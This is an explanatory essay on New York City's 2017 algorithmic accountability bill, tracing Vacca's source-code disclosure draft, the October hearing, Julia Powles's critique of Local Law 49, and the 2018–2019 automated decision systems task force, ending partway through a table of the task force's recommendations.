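# Julia Powles on New York City's 2017 Algorithmic Accountability Bill

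## The first draft of the bill and the October 2017 hearing

In August 2017, James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced Int. 1696, a bill on the algorithms that city agencies use to make decisions about residents. His first draft would have made agencies publish the source code of those systems. The legal scholar Julia Powles and two colleagues testified on the draft in October. In December the Council passed a different text, which set up a task force instead, and Powles assessed the outcome in The New Yorker in *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable*. She was then a researcher at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in the city, in a group that worked on algorithmic accountability, or how people can learn how an automated decision was made and contest it.

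The bill drew notice partly because it had no obvious precedent. Vacca told Education Week (2017) that, to his knowledge, the Council was the first legislative body of any size in the country to take up the subject. Jim Dwyer wrote in an August 2017 New York Times column that the bill's principles could matter as much to the city as its 2002 smoking ban. The bill also followed a recent scandal. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had examined the scores that one company's program gave to 7,000 people to predict whether they would commit further crimes. The predictions were wrong about 40 percent of the time, and the program falsely marked black people as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white people.

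### Automated decision systems in the city

An algorithm is a set of rules for solving a problem. The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) defines an automated decision system as a computerized algorithm that makes decisions or helps someone make them. The term covers simple formulas as well as machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data. Source code is the human-readable instructions from which programmers build such a system. City staff write some of this code, and much of the rest comes from vendors, private companies that sell software or data services to an agency and often treat their code as a commercial secret.

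The uses Powles lists include programs that match students with schools, assess teachers, root out Medicaid fraud and help building inspectors manage their workloads. Formulas also guide how many police officers each precinct gets. In school matching, students rank the high schools they want, and each school has its own admissions rules and preferences. The program uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which first enters every student at the top school on his or her list. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those who stand highest under its rules and rejects the others. Rejected students move to the next school on their lists and compete with the students it has provisionally kept, who can still lose their places. The rounds continue until no rejected student has a school left to try. A child who ends up at a sixth choice has therefore been rejected by five schools in favor of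 applicants who stood higher under those schools' rules.

### How a bill becomes law

A Council member introduces a bill at a meeting of the full Council, which refers it to a committee. The committee holds a hearing and may lay the bill over, which leaves time to amend it. If the committee and then the full Council approve the bill, it goes to the mayor. The mayor can sign it, veto it or do nothing, as the programmer Sumana Harihareswara explained in *Bill 1696 and Learning Old Systems* (2017). A two-thirds majority of the Council can override a veto, and a bill becomes law without a signature if the mayor takes no action for 30 days. Two bills became law this way on 20 August 2017, according to the New York City Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting* (2017), four days before Vacca introduced his.

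### Vacca's motive

Vacca, a Democrat from the East Bronx who chaired the Council's Committee on Technology, was an unlikely author for such a bill. He admitted to Dwyer that in the 1980s he had told an aide that replacing the office typewriters with word processors would waste money. He was then a district manager in the Bronx, and formulas stood in the way when he asked for more police officers. "To this day, I don't know what is the formula the police use," he said in City & State's *Secret Formulas* (2017). He told Powles that his local precinct could not adequately explain the criteria behind its staffing.

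The Bronx also had an older grievance from the 1970s, when officials reportedly used a formula devised for the Fire Department by the New York City-RAND Institute to justify closing fire stations in the borough just as arson there was surging. Vacca complained that a council member could not argue with a decision when nobody would explain its basis. He did not claim that the city's current algorithms were biased.

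He was about to leave office because of the city's term limits. From May 2017 he and two of his staff, Zachary Hecht and Malaika Jabali, worked on a draft. He credited three critics of data-driven systems, danah boyd, Kate Crawford and Cathy O'Neil, with shaping it, as Harihareswara noted in *Supporting Int 1696-2017 for Source Code Transparency in New York City* (2017).

### The text of August 2017

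The draft would have added one subdivision to the city's open data law. Gotham Gazette's *City Council Hears Testimony on 'Open Data 2.0' Bills* describes that law as a 2012 statute under which agencies publish their non-confidential data on a public web portal. The Council's minutes contain the draft's full text.

The bill's opening clause covered any agency that used "an algorithm or any other method of automated processing system of data" for targeting services to people, imposing penalties on them, or policing. The agency had to publish the system's source code on its website. It also had to let any user submit data to the system "for self-testing" and receive the result. A parent, for example, could enter a child's details, change one of them and see whether the outcome changed. A closing section gave agencies 120 days to comply once the bill became law.

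Jen Kagan, in *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*, puts the first draft of the bill at 71 words, Powles at about a hundred, and City & State at 150. All three are right, depending on which parts are counted. The new subdivision has 71 words including the item numbers, the operative text with its lead-in and effective date has about 110, and the title and enacting formula bring the total to roughly 150.

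The short subdivision did not define an algorithm, made no exception for security, privacy or proprietary information, and set no penalty for an agency that ignored it. It also did not require agencies to publish any of the data that went into a system. Dwyer presented the self-testing clause as a way to audit programs that the city leased from private companies, but the wording imposed both duties on every system, whoever owned it.

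### The hearing of 16 October 2017

So many people came to the committee's hearing that it had to move to a larger room at City Hall, and even there, Kagan reports, it was standing room only. Vacca said no meeting of the committee had ever drawn more people. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, nobody present disputed that transparency was a worthy goal, but they disagreed about how to achieve it.

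Civil liberties groups supported the draft, chiefly because secrecy hides mistakes. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) explained in written testimony how errors enter at each stage. Programmers choose which factors count and how much weight each gets. They may train a system on records that reflect past discrimination. Officials who do not understand the program must then either ignore its results or follow them blindly. The NYCLU's most telling example came from Colorado, where programmers made more than 900 mistakes when translating the rules for public benefits into code, and the state wrongly denied Medicaid to pregnant women and cancer patients. Outsiders can catch such mistakes only by comparing the code with the rules.

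Getting such information through public records requests was slow. In *Testimony of the Brennan Center for Justice*, Rachel Levinson-Waldman (2017) told the committee about her attempt to learn how the police department forecasts where crime will occur. The department expected to spend about $45 million on the program over five years. She filed a request under the state's freedom of information law in July 2016. The department refused it in a one-page letter and rejected her appeal. It handed over some documents only after the center, a law and policy institute, sued that December, and it still withheld the source code.

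Public defenders worried most about bail. Judges already had tools that estimate whether a defendant will return to court, and the city was redesigning them. City & State cites a working paper in which simulations using city arrests from 2008 to 2013 showed that such tools could cut the number of people in detention by 42 percent with no increase in crime. Brooklyn Defender Services objected to the factors these tools use. Its lawyers said that homelessness, unemployment and earlier convictions may predict a missed court date, but that they also reflect how society has treated the defendant.

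In *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, Noel Hidalgo (2017) spoke for BetaNYC, a civic technology group, and wanted the bill to go further. He asked for an annual report on agencies' use of algorithms, a central catalog, a short, plain description of each system with its purpose and data sources, and a right for members of the public to enforce the law. He believed that no trade secret should prevent government from being accountable.

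The city's technology department opposed the draft as written. Don Sunderland, a deputy commissioner, said that it would provide "a roadmap for bad actors to attack crucial city systems." He added that the danger was greatest with old software, where staff might struggle even to identify the relevant code. An attendee, abehmiel, recorded more of his arguments in *My notes of the NYCC Tech Committee meeting*, but warns that the notes may contain errors. According to these notes, Sunderland also said that the self-testing clause would force his staff to create a new body of software, that users could make up data until they got the answer they wanted, and that code plays only a small part in most decisions.

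This testimony mixes two risks. One is intrusion, where an attacker uses published code to break into a system. Programmers at the hearing answered that public scrutiny makes software safer, and one cited OpenSSL, the openly published program that secures much of the traffic on the internet. That answer is stronger for code that many experts read than for an agency's forgotten, decades-old program. The other risk is gaming, where an applicant who knows what triggers a fraud check arranges an application to avoid it. The police had made a similar claim about patrols. Levinson-Waldman called that risk remote, since forecasts direct officers to small areas for part of a shift and do not reveal where each officer is. Her reply does not apply to benefit fraud, where one hidden criterion may be the only safeguard.

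Craig Campbell, who also testified for the administration, pointed out that the draft's wording was broad. "I mean, if you use a computer program, you're using an algorithm," he said. But the officials could not say how much the draft would have covered in practice. The city had no comprehensive list of its data analytics teams, according to abehmiel's notes.

Taline Sanassarian, policy director of Tech:NYC, a trade group with about 500 members, warned that a requirement to post proprietary information online could have "a chilling effect on local companies" that might otherwise work for the city, Education Week reported. A company whose product is its code might well rather lose one customer than show its competitors how the product works. Harihareswara, who also testified, thought the remedy was for the city's purchasing rules to require that code written with taxpayers' money be public.

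### Code without data

According to abehmiel, researchers from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy told the committee that source code was a good beginning, but that algorithms cannot be transparent unless the data are. The same algorithm can give different results after training on different data. For example, a program might score defendants by multiplying their number of missed court dates by a weight. The code contains the multiplication, but the weight comes from old case records and might be 2 in one city and 5 in another. Someone with only the code would know that missed dates count, but not how much, and could not tell whether the records were fair.

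The Princeton group therefore wanted agencies to disclose how they collected their data and to publish statistical summaries of it. If the records were private, agencies could release synthetic data, which are artificial records that keep the overall patterns without describing any real person.

Vacca often cited the example of a child assigned to a sixth-choice school, but the algorithm behind that assignment was already public. Neil Dorosin, who had helped set up the system, told Education Week that anyone could read about it on Wikipedia and find the schools' admissions rules in the annual directory. "A lot of people still don't get it," he said. Disappointed families lack an explanation of which schools turned their child down and under which rule.

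### The example of FST

The strongest evidence for publishing code came from forensic science. FST, the Forensic Statistical Tool, was a program that the city's crime laboratory used on DNA samples that might contain material from several people. Programs of this kind compare two explanations of the evidence by computing a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | the suspect contributed) / P(evidence | an unknown person contributed instead)

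A ratio of 1,000 means that the observed DNA is 1,000 times more probable if the sample contains the suspect's DNA than if it contains a stranger's instead. The ratio depends on assumptions in the program, such as how often fragments of DNA fail to show up in a small sample. A mistake in that part of the code changes the number that a jury hears, and no one can detect the mistake from the number alone.

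A lawyer from the Legal Aid Society's DNA unit told the committee that defendants could not verify FST's calculations, although people had gone to prison because of them. According to abehmiel's notes, she said that the source code contained an error and that different programs of this type could give different answers in the same case. ProPublica had asked a federal court in September 2017 to unseal the code, arguing that innocent people might have gone to prison because of the program's design. The judge granted the motion in October.

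FST's code was now public, but hardly anyone could understand it. Kagan writes that the public learned what the code implied from a 60-page review by a master's student in computer science. Someone checking such a program has to know both the programming language and the statistics of DNA mixtures, and must work out what the calculation should be before seeing where the program departs from it. Kagan tried a similar exercise with the code for a home internet router, which its maker had published after a lawsuit. The download was 277 megabytes, and the only part meant for human readers was the instructions for building the software.

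She concludes that Vacca's draft would have left the people affected by the algorithms to decipher them. The criticism is fair, since the draft neither provided for a competent reader nor set aside money to pay one. But it is a weaker argument for secrecy than it may seem, because one such reader can inform everyone else, as the FST review did, and that reader needs the code.

### The testimony of Powles, Nissenbaum and Ristenpart

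Powles testified with Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher known for her work on privacy, and Thomas Ristenpart, a computer security researcher, both of Cornell Tech. According to abehmiel, they welcomed the proposal as bold but thought that it raised privacy problems and did not guarantee that a system was accurate or fit for its purpose. An agency could publish the full source code of a bad program and still comply with the bill.

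They also doubted the self-testing clause. They said that letting the public query a closed system would burden agencies, and that learning anything reliable usually takes thousands of queries. Simple arithmetic supports the second point, because each query shows how the system treats only one combination of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. A parent who enters one child's details learns one result, which may be useful, but cannot tell from it whether the system treats one group of children worse than another.

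Their main warning was about companies. Powles recalls telling the committee that the argument from proprietary information might thwart any attempt at transparency, because it gave vendors too much room to make "broad and baseless" claims to secrecy. Outsiders cannot easily test a company's claim that disclosure would harm it, because the evidence is in the material the company wants to withhold.

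The three proposed a compromise between full disclosure of the source code and no disclosure, with particular emphasis on the data that drive the city's systems. This is a form of qualified transparency, which gives each audience what it needs to judge a system without publishing everything. It answers several of the objections raised that day. A description of the data helps an intruder less than a complete program does, and it addresses the Princeton researchers' point about training. But someone still has to decide how much disclosure is enough, and a vendor can claim secrecy over its data as readily as over its code. The compromise would work only if the city were willing to contest such claims.

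Vacca told Education Week that his office was "thrilled" with the feedback and would revise the bill significantly. He had already suggested that the city appoint an expert to judge how open and fair its agencies' formulas were. According to abehmiel's notes, someone at the hearing asked whether a commission might oversee them.

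## The law that passed and what Powles wrote about it

An intermediate draft of Vacca's bill would have required agencies to report to the task force. The version that became law, Int. 1696-A, kept the task force but dropped that requirement.

The intermediate draft would have met many of the objections from October. Agencies would have given their information to a small appointed group rather than publishing it online. As long as the group kept the information confidential, it would not have helped intruders, applicants trying to evade fraud checks, or vendors' competitors. The city would also have had to find out which systems it was running, which its own officials could not say at the hearing.

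The New York City Council's record of the bill lists no vote on that draft. The Committee on Technology adopted the final wording on 7 December, and the full Council passed it on 11 December. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* reports that the Council's vote was unanimous.

Both camps from the October hearing welcomed the final text, largely because it settled none of the questions they had fought over. The Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) records that Tech:NYC had called the first draft "unworkable". Tech:NYC's executive director, Julie Samuels, now said she was glad that "all stakeholders" would have a say, according to Vice's *New York City Passes Bill to Study Biases in Algorithms*. Rashida Richardson, a lawyer at the NYCLU, still thought it best to open the code to everyone, but she told Vice that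 the city should not bulldoze through the issue and that one model of transparency might not suit every system.

### The text of Local Law 49

The act, which became Local Law 49, applies to agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. These include the police and fire departments, but not the district attorneys, whom voters elect, or the courts, which the state runs. The law covers all of those agencies' automated decision systems that affect the public, including those that only "assist in making decisions".

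Because the definition includes the word "assist", it covers a risk score even if an official reads it and then decides independently. The city had argued in October that its algorithms mostly supplement human decisions, and a narrower definition would have excluded nearly all of them. But the complaint that city officials made about the first draft also applies to this definition, since a formula in a spreadsheet could qualify.

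The law leaves it to the task force to narrow the field. Its report had to make recommendations on six subjects:

- criteria for choosing which systems the task force's other proposals should cover
- a procedure through which a person affected by a decision can request and receive an explanation of it
- a procedure for finding out whether a system disproportionately affects people of a particular age, race, religion, gender, disability, citizenship status or other listed category
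- a procedure for dealing with cases in which a system of that kind has harmed someone
- a process for publishing enough about each system to let the public "meaningfully assess" how it works and how the city uses it, including technical information "where appropriate"
- the feasibility of archiving the systems, along with the data used to build and run them.

The law does not define a disproportionate effect, so whether a program has one can depend on the measure used. For example, a fraud check might flag 200 of every 1,000 applicants born abroad and 100 of every 1,000 born in the United States, twice the rate for the foreign-born. If half of the flagged applicants in each group did commit fraud, the flags are equally accurate for both groups, and an agency might defend the program on that ground. But the program has still flagged 100 innocent people in every 1,000 foreign-born applicants,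 compared with 50 in every 1,000 born in the United States.

The provision on harm applies only to systems that the city has found to have a disproportionate effect. A coding error that cut off benefits for people of every background would not be covered. Poverty is also not one of the listed categories. Joshua Norkin, a lawyer with the Legal Aid Society, objected that the city's bail tool used stand-ins for poverty, such as whether a defendant has a working telephone. A finding against that tool would have to be based on another category, such as race.

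The archive would help people who challenge old decisions, since a lawyer needs the version of the program the agency used at the time. But the law lets the task force leave out any system the city had already retired. That exception would cover FST, the DNA program, which the city no longer used for new cases. ProPublica reports that FST's inventors had acknowledged a 30 percent margin of error for one key input, and that the program could not account for relatives sharing DNA. Three days after the Council passed the bill, city officials said at another Council hearing that they saw no need to revisit the thousands of cases that had relied on FST.

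### Appointments, deadlines and exemptions

The mayor, or someone he designates, appoints the task force's members and chair. The members must include experts on the fairness, accountability and transparency of automated systems, and people from charities that represent those affected. The law sets no number of members and gives the Council no say in choosing them, so the mayor would pick the people who examined the agencies whose heads he also picked. Civil liberties groups saw the risk at once, and the American Civil Liberties Union began lobbying his office over the membership, according to Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model*. The law also does not specify whether the task force must hold public hearings, as Harihareswara pointed out a few days after the vote.

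The mayor had 120 days to convene the task force, which then had 18 months to report to him and to the speaker of the Council. He had to put the report online within 10 days of receiving it, and the task force would dissolve 60 days after submitting it. The law creates no later body to check what the city did with the advice.

The exemptions cover information whose disclosure would break another law, interfere with police investigations or operations, endanger public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. The law doesn't require anyone to disclose such information, and the mayor or the chair may keep people out of meetings that might deal with it. The rule on meetings makes no exception for the task force's own members. Read literally, it would let the chair exclude a member who is an expert on algorithmic fairness from a discussion of a vendor's product.

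The law also provides no test for a claim that information is proprietary. A company does not have to show that disclosure would hurt it, and nobody is assigned to decide whether the claim is valid. Powles had warned the committee about this kind of claim in October. The wording helped the police too. They had argued that the first draft would deprive them of a tactical advantage, and the exemption for "operations" is broad enough to cover much of what a police department does.

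Under the last clause, nothing in the law requires "compliance with the task force's recommendations", so an agency could reject all of them without breaking any rule.

### Passage without a signature

Mayor Bill de Blasio neither approved nor vetoed the bill within the 30 days he had, so it became law without him on 11 January 2018. His office had scheduled a hearing on it for 18 December 2017. He returned it unsigned on 17 January, as the city clerk certifies at the foot of the New York City Council's official copy. Some accounts wrongly say that he signed it. Business Insider's *The first bill to examine 'algorithmic bias' in government agencies* dates the signing to December 2017, and Galen Stump's *New York City's Push for Accountable Algorithms* dates it to 11 January 2018.

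The missing signature is poor evidence that de Blasio disliked the law, since other city bills took effect the same way in 2017.

### What Powles thought bold

Powles published her article while the bill was still awaiting the mayor's decision. It was online by 20 December 2017, when a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *Opening up the black box* (2017), linked to it. Her title calls the city's attempt "bold" because she thought it bold to try at all, and "flawed" because of the means the city had chosen.

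She called for boldness, arguing that New York was the first American city to pass such a law and that other governments, including some abroad, were likely to take notice. The NYCLU's *City Council Passes First Bill in Nation to Address Transparency* praises the bill for taking "such a broad view of the problem". Data & Society, a research institute in New York, expected the task force's findings to serve as a model for other cities and states, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Local Law 49*.

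Within days of Powles's article, Andrea Capocci discussed it in the Italian newspaper il manifesto, in a piece published in English as *Are the algorithms discriminating?* Capocci thought the law could set a standard for cities, but concluded from the loss of the source code clause that Italian local authorities had little hope of using their bargaining power against contractors if even New York could not.

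Capocci also compared the law with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which was to apply from May 2018. The regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. New York's definition is wider in one respect, because it includes systems that merely assist an official. But Europeans could invoke an existing right, while New Yorkers had to wait for a task force to recommend a procedure and then for the city to adopt it. Two legal scholars whom Capocci cites conceded that trade secrets might limit the European regulation too.

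### A task force that has to ask

Powles's first objection is that the law gave the task force no power to demand information from city agencies. To advise on automated decision systems, the task force would have to know which ones the city had, what data went into them and what the contracts with vendors allowed, but it would have to rely on what agencies chose to disclose. The Council itself had already failed to get basic facts. Powles wrote that there was "no readily accessible public information on how much the city spends on algorithmic services", nor on how much of New Yorkers' data it shared with contractors. If the Council, which approves the city's budget, could not learn what the city was spending on algorithms, an advisory panel with no legal powers was unlikely to do better.

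Powles told Government Technology that officials had "downscaled their ambitions" and chosen a task force "because it was the uncontroversial path."

Vacca argued in his defense that the subject was new and difficult. He told Government Technology that he had known his bill was ambitious and that changes were a normal part of the legislative process. In Gizmodo's *New York City Wants to Audit the Powerful Algorithms*, he said the drafting had raised complex legal and technical questions. He expected the administration and the next Council to consider the task force's recommendations, and he had not ruled out publishing source code later, saying that "as of now, no measures are off the table."

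This is a good reason not to impose a rule on every agency at once. The October hearing had shown that the first draft treated very different systems alike, and 18 months of study might have produced something better. But the need for study does not answer Powles's criticism, because the people doing the study need access to the facts. The intermediate draft would have given them that access without forcing anyone to publish code. Vacca was also about to leave the Council, so he would not be there to press for the measures he had dropped.

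A better reply is that the task force might not need legal powers of its own, because the mayor appoints the head of every agency that the law covers and could order them all to cooperate. Powles's objection therefore shows that the task force's success would depend on the mayor's goodwill, not that it would fail. His administration had opposed the first draft.

### The city's buying power

Her second objection is about vendors' claims to secrecy, which the city treats as a reason not to disclose how their systems work. As the customer, the city could refuse to buy a system unless the vendor agreed to let outsiders examine it. Local Law 49 does not make the city bargain for this, and its exemptions protect proprietary information regardless of the terms of purchase.

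*Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), a paper on data management, predicts that the law will probably affect industry practice anyway, because agencies so often buy their systems from private firms. By Powles's argument, that would happen only if the agencies made disclosure a condition of the sale.

Ellen Goodman, a Rutgers law professor who had helped prepare expert testimony for the Council, shared this concern. She told Government Technology that she feared the task force would defer too much to companies' "broad claims of trade secrecy", and that New York had the power to push back. Her proposal was more modest than Vacca's first draft. The source code could stay private, but independent auditors would check each system for bias, and the city would explain what information and criteria each system uses. The city could write these conditions into its contracts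 from the start.

Charlie Moffett, a graduate student who had studied algorithmic bias for San Francisco's chief data officer, told Vice that cities frequently did not fight contract terms that kept a vendor's algorithm secret, and then could not legally release it. This is one researcher's experience, not a survey, but it shows that a city that cites its contracts as a reason for secrecy may be citing terms it never tried to change.

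### The city's defense

Freddi Goldstein, a spokeswoman for the mayor, defended the city's position to Powles by saying that the city had contracts to honor and that vendors would walk away if it made them reveal their code.

The point about contracts is sound for agreements already in force. If an agency has promised to keep a vendor's code secret for five years, it cannot publish the code in the second year without breaching the contract and perhaps paying damages. But such contracts expire, and the city can decide now what to ask for in the next ones. A law could have applied only to new contracts and renewals. Powles complained that Local Law 49 did not do even this.

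The threat that vendors would leave is harder to judge. Stump, like Tech:NYC in October, thought companies might refuse to supply the city if they had to release their source code. Harihareswara told Vice that she would not feel a chilling effect herself, and did not think the programmers she knew would either. But she was an independent consultant, so her answer is weak evidence of how companies would react if their main asset were a secret program. Norkin argued that the city has no duty to protect a private company's profits. That is true, but the city has its own interest in being able to buy software that works.

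Goodman and Robert Brauneis found that most cities disclose nothing about their use of AI because they fear repercussions from the companies that supply it, according to Government Technology. That could support Goldstein, since other cities evidently believed the threat too. It could equally mean that vendors seldom have to carry out the threat because cities give in first. Much would depend on the market, since a company with the only suitable product could refuse New York's terms with little risk, while one with several rivals could lose a very large customer to them.

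A legislature can also forbid vendors to claim trade secrecy, so that none can win an exemption by holding out against a single agency. Idaho later did this for pretrial risk assessments, which judges use in bail decisions, according to comments to New York's task force published by the AI Now Institute (2019). The law covers only one kind of tool, and its passage does not prove that vendors stayed, but it shows that a government serving far fewer people than New York's was willing to risk losing them.

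Goldstein's warning applies most strongly to Vacca's first draft, which would have put vendors' code on a public website where competitors could read it. It applies much less to Goodman's proposal, because an auditor bound to secrecy can examine a program without passing it to a rival. Some companies might refuse even a confidential audit, but the city would then know that nobody outside the company had been allowed to check the system it was buying.

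Goodman and Powles (2019) later examined corporate control of a city's data and services in *Urbanism Under Google*, which looked at a district that Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, planned to build in Toronto. They identified privatization, "platformization" and domination as the main challenges the project posed for public government. They wrote that the public had no chance to scrutinize many of its most consequential features during the first 18 months.

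## The task force of 2018 and 2019

Mayor de Blasio announced the task force on 16 May 2018, five days after the law's deadline for convening it. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) gives the fullest chronology of the task force's work. Critics wrote this "shadow report" as a counterpart to the official one. Rashida Richardson, who had spoken for the NYCLU when the bill passed, edited it at the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University. Many of her contributors had lobbied the task force and so were parties to the dispute, but the official report confirms much of what they describe.

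### Members and meetings

The task force ended with 17 members and three chairs, according to its final report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). All three chairs worked for the city. Jeff Thamkittikasem ran the Mayor's Office of Operations, Brittny Saunders was a deputy commissioner at the human rights commission, and Kelly Jin was the city's chief analytics officer. Six of the 17 members were also city officials, from the police, education, transportation, social services and child welfare agencies and the mayor's criminal justice office. In total, city employees held nine of the 20 places.

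The outsiders included Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist whose appointment Technical.ly reported, and Solon Barocas of Cornell and Microsoft Research, who studies fairness in machine learning. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, and Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC were also members, but Powles was not.

In January 2018 a group of advocates and researchers asked Mayor de Blasio not to appoint anyone from the police department, the criminal justice office or the medical examiner's office, which had created FST. They argued that lawsuits or public criticism over these offices' systems gave the agencies a conflict of interest. De Blasio appointed officials from the first two anyway. The best argument for appointing them was that they could explain their agencies' systems to the other members.

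Albert Fox Cahn, who became the task force's best-known critic, stood in for his employer, the head of a Muslim civil rights group, and was not formally a member. He left in January 2019 to found a privacy organization, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which republished his Fast Company article about the experience. He wrote that city officials first proposed only half a dozen meetings. The task force's unpaid members, who had other jobs, eventually held more than a dozen full meetings and several dozen smaller ones.

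In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, testimony to the Council, Cahn and O'Sullivan (2019) say that city staff largely ran the process. Staff set the agendas, and members commented on plans officials had already made. The Jain Family Foundation, an outside body, began by giving background briefings and moved on to writing a first draft of the report. Members complained, and the city phased the foundation out. The official report mentions only "external support".

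The task force met in private and published no minutes, reasoning that members would speak more freely. It had no website until November 2018, and the site did not list the members until February 2019. In *Testimony to NYCC Oversight Hearing Local Law 49 of 2018*, Hidalgo (2019) counted two press releases and two scheduled public hearings as the task force's visible output by April 2019.

The first public forum took place on 30 April 2019, more than 11 months after the appointments. Invited experts had two hours and the public had one, but the chairs ended the public's hour 30 minutes early after people began asking about the task force's secrecy. At the second forum, on 30 May, Chancey Fleet, a blind technology educator, explained how a system can fail people who are rare in its data. For example, software that directs traffic might classify a wheelchair user as a bicycle because of the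 wheels, and an automated vehicle relying on it could kill that person.

Over the summer the task force held smaller sessions around the city. Richardson writes that the task force never advertised them on its website. The official report gives the number of public meetings as seven, but it describes two forums and six community sessions, a total of eight.

### What counts as an automated decision system

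The task force spent much of its first year debating the meaning of a term the law had already defined. Officials objected that the definition, which includes tools that only assist in a decision, could cover a clerk who adds up numbers in a spreadsheet and acts on the total. Cahn recalls them warning that every calculator would be regulated and that building a summary table in Excel would need approval from several agencies. The officials preferred a definition limited to algorithms and advanced machine learning.

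Cahn replied that some of the most powerful automation in government runs on Excel or short scripts. Suppose a caseworker's spreadsheet adds up points for income, household size and missed appointments, and the agency stops benefits for anyone who scores below 50. The arithmetic is no more advanced than in a spreadsheet that tracks the budget for office supplies, but an error could leave a family without food. A definition based on technical sophistication would exclude both spreadsheets. Whittaker, quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, wanted to judge a system by its purpose and context, which would include the benefits spreadsheet and could exclude the budget.

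A coalition of advocates and researchers had offered a way to do this in August 2018. Its letter, which the AI Now Institute later published with other comments to the task force, defined an automated decision system as "any software, system, or process that aims to aid or replace human decision making". To avoid examining every spreadsheet, agencies could then exclude whole categories, such as short-lived Excel formulas, if they published the exclusions with reasons and let the public challenge them. But the word "process" could cover much more than computers. Cahn says the task force debated whether the police department's printed patrol guide might count, or the entrance exam for the city's selective high schools, so officials had some reason to fear a limitless definition.

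In *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, a history written for Cahn's organization, Greyerbiehl (2020) points out that the coalition agreed on a definition within weeks. The comparison is weak because the coalition's members were allies and none would have had to apply the definition inside an agency.

In May 2019 the task force posted a checklist for deciding whether a tool qualified as an automated decision system. According to the transcript, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force's *Public Engagement Forum* (2019), Thamkittikasem told the second forum that the entire task force had reviewed the checklist. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law group, noted that members said at the same forum that they had not agreed on it. They never reached agreement, and the final report keeps the law's definition and proposes ranking systems by priority instead.

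The first of the law's six subjects was how to choose which systems the task force's other proposals should cover. Members could therefore have accepted a broad definition at the outset and argued about which systems deserved the most scrutiny.

### The hearing of 4 April 2019

Peter Koo, who now chaired the Council's technology committee, called the task force's leaders to a hearing on their progress. Thamkittikasem testified that settling which tools the law covered had "taken more time than we originally thought that it would take". He also said that the task force was "not going to produce a list of algorithms in use by the city". The task force's chairs admitted that it had not yet examined any city systems. Thamkittikasem told the committee that his office would draft the final report.

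Two members then testified against the task force's direction. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, said that the city had identified no systems despite numerous requests. The day before the hearing, it had suggested that it might provide two examples, without giving a date. They also described "ADS Cards", standard forms on which the people who built or ran a system would record details about it. The city had made the task force drop the project at the start of 2019, for reasons the two members said were unclear.

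They asked the Council to urge the city to supply enough information and examples for concrete recommendations and, if the city refused, to amend the law to give task force members legal authority to demand this material. They also asked the Council to extend the deadline if collecting the information took longer, and to supervise the task force more closely.

In *Open Algorithms Law*, testimony from the research institute Data & Society, Haven and Selbst (2019) argued that the law itself required this access, because its mandate concerns "agency automated decision systems", a term it defines separately from automated decision systems in general. They added that fairness depends on the setting, so knowing the trade-offs in a bail assessment does not help anyone understand those in school choice. They predicted that without real cases the task force could make only obvious recommendations,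 such as testing systems for bias.

Koo followed up on 26 April with 13 groups of questions, including one about whether the report would record members' dissents. By then journalists were describing the task force as "fracturing" and "stalling", according to PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019).

### What members asked for and what they received

Some members and their allies wanted a complete list of the city's systems. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked only for examples and "basic details" about systems in use. Neither request went as far as Vacca's first draft.

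Members never received a list of the tools agencies were using, and they received no examples before the April hearing. By 30 May two agencies had presented tools. By the end the task force had reviewed four examples, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Its report does not name or describe these examples. Members also heard from other city offices, but on general matters such as purchasing rules and privacy procedures.

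The city's stated reasons in April were privacy and security. The final report adds legal restrictions, proprietary information and the difficulty of identifying systems under such a broad definition. Because of this last difficulty, members could not see any systems until they agreed on what counted as one, so they had to debate the definition without seeing examples.

These reasons justify withholding some things, such as residents' records or details that would help an attacker, but not the name and purpose of a program. A week after the hearing, AI Now published a chart of city systems compiled from press reports and public documents. The chart was incomplete, but it shows that the city could have begun a list without a settled definition or confidential material.

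The comments AI Now published also show why details matter. Cynthia Conti-Cook, a Legal Aid lawyer, described a tool that the probation department used to recommend sentences for young people. A Canadian team had built it from Canadian data, and she did not believe anyone had validated it in New York. It counted factors such as family structure and access to after-school activities toward a young person's risk, and a probation officer could move only one step up or down from its result. Task force members could not have deduced the data's origin or the limit on the officer's discretion from general principles, and the city could have disclosed both without revealing anyone's records.

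Cahn also alleges that the city withheld "model cards" it already had for dozens of systems. These documents record a system's performance, intended use and training data. The city rejected his account of the process as a whole. A spokesman did not answer when a reporter asked why the task force had provided no catalog, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn*.

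### The official report

De Blasio released the report on 19 November 2019, along with an order creating an algorithms officer. The task force had collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. Its central proposal was a permanent office, which it called an "Organizational Structure", to write citywide guidelines, advise agencies, collect information about their systems and respond to the public. It also recommended more money and staff for agencies, training for their employees, and public education.

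In an appendix, the task force matched its proposals to the law's six subjects. The table below shows what it recommended on each and what it left undecided.

| Subject | Recommendation | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which systems to cover | Rank them by traits such as complexity, use of personal information and effect on liberty or finances | How much each trait counts and where high priority begins |
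| Explaining decisions | Create an online portal for questions and guidelines for agencies' replies | Any deadline for a reply |
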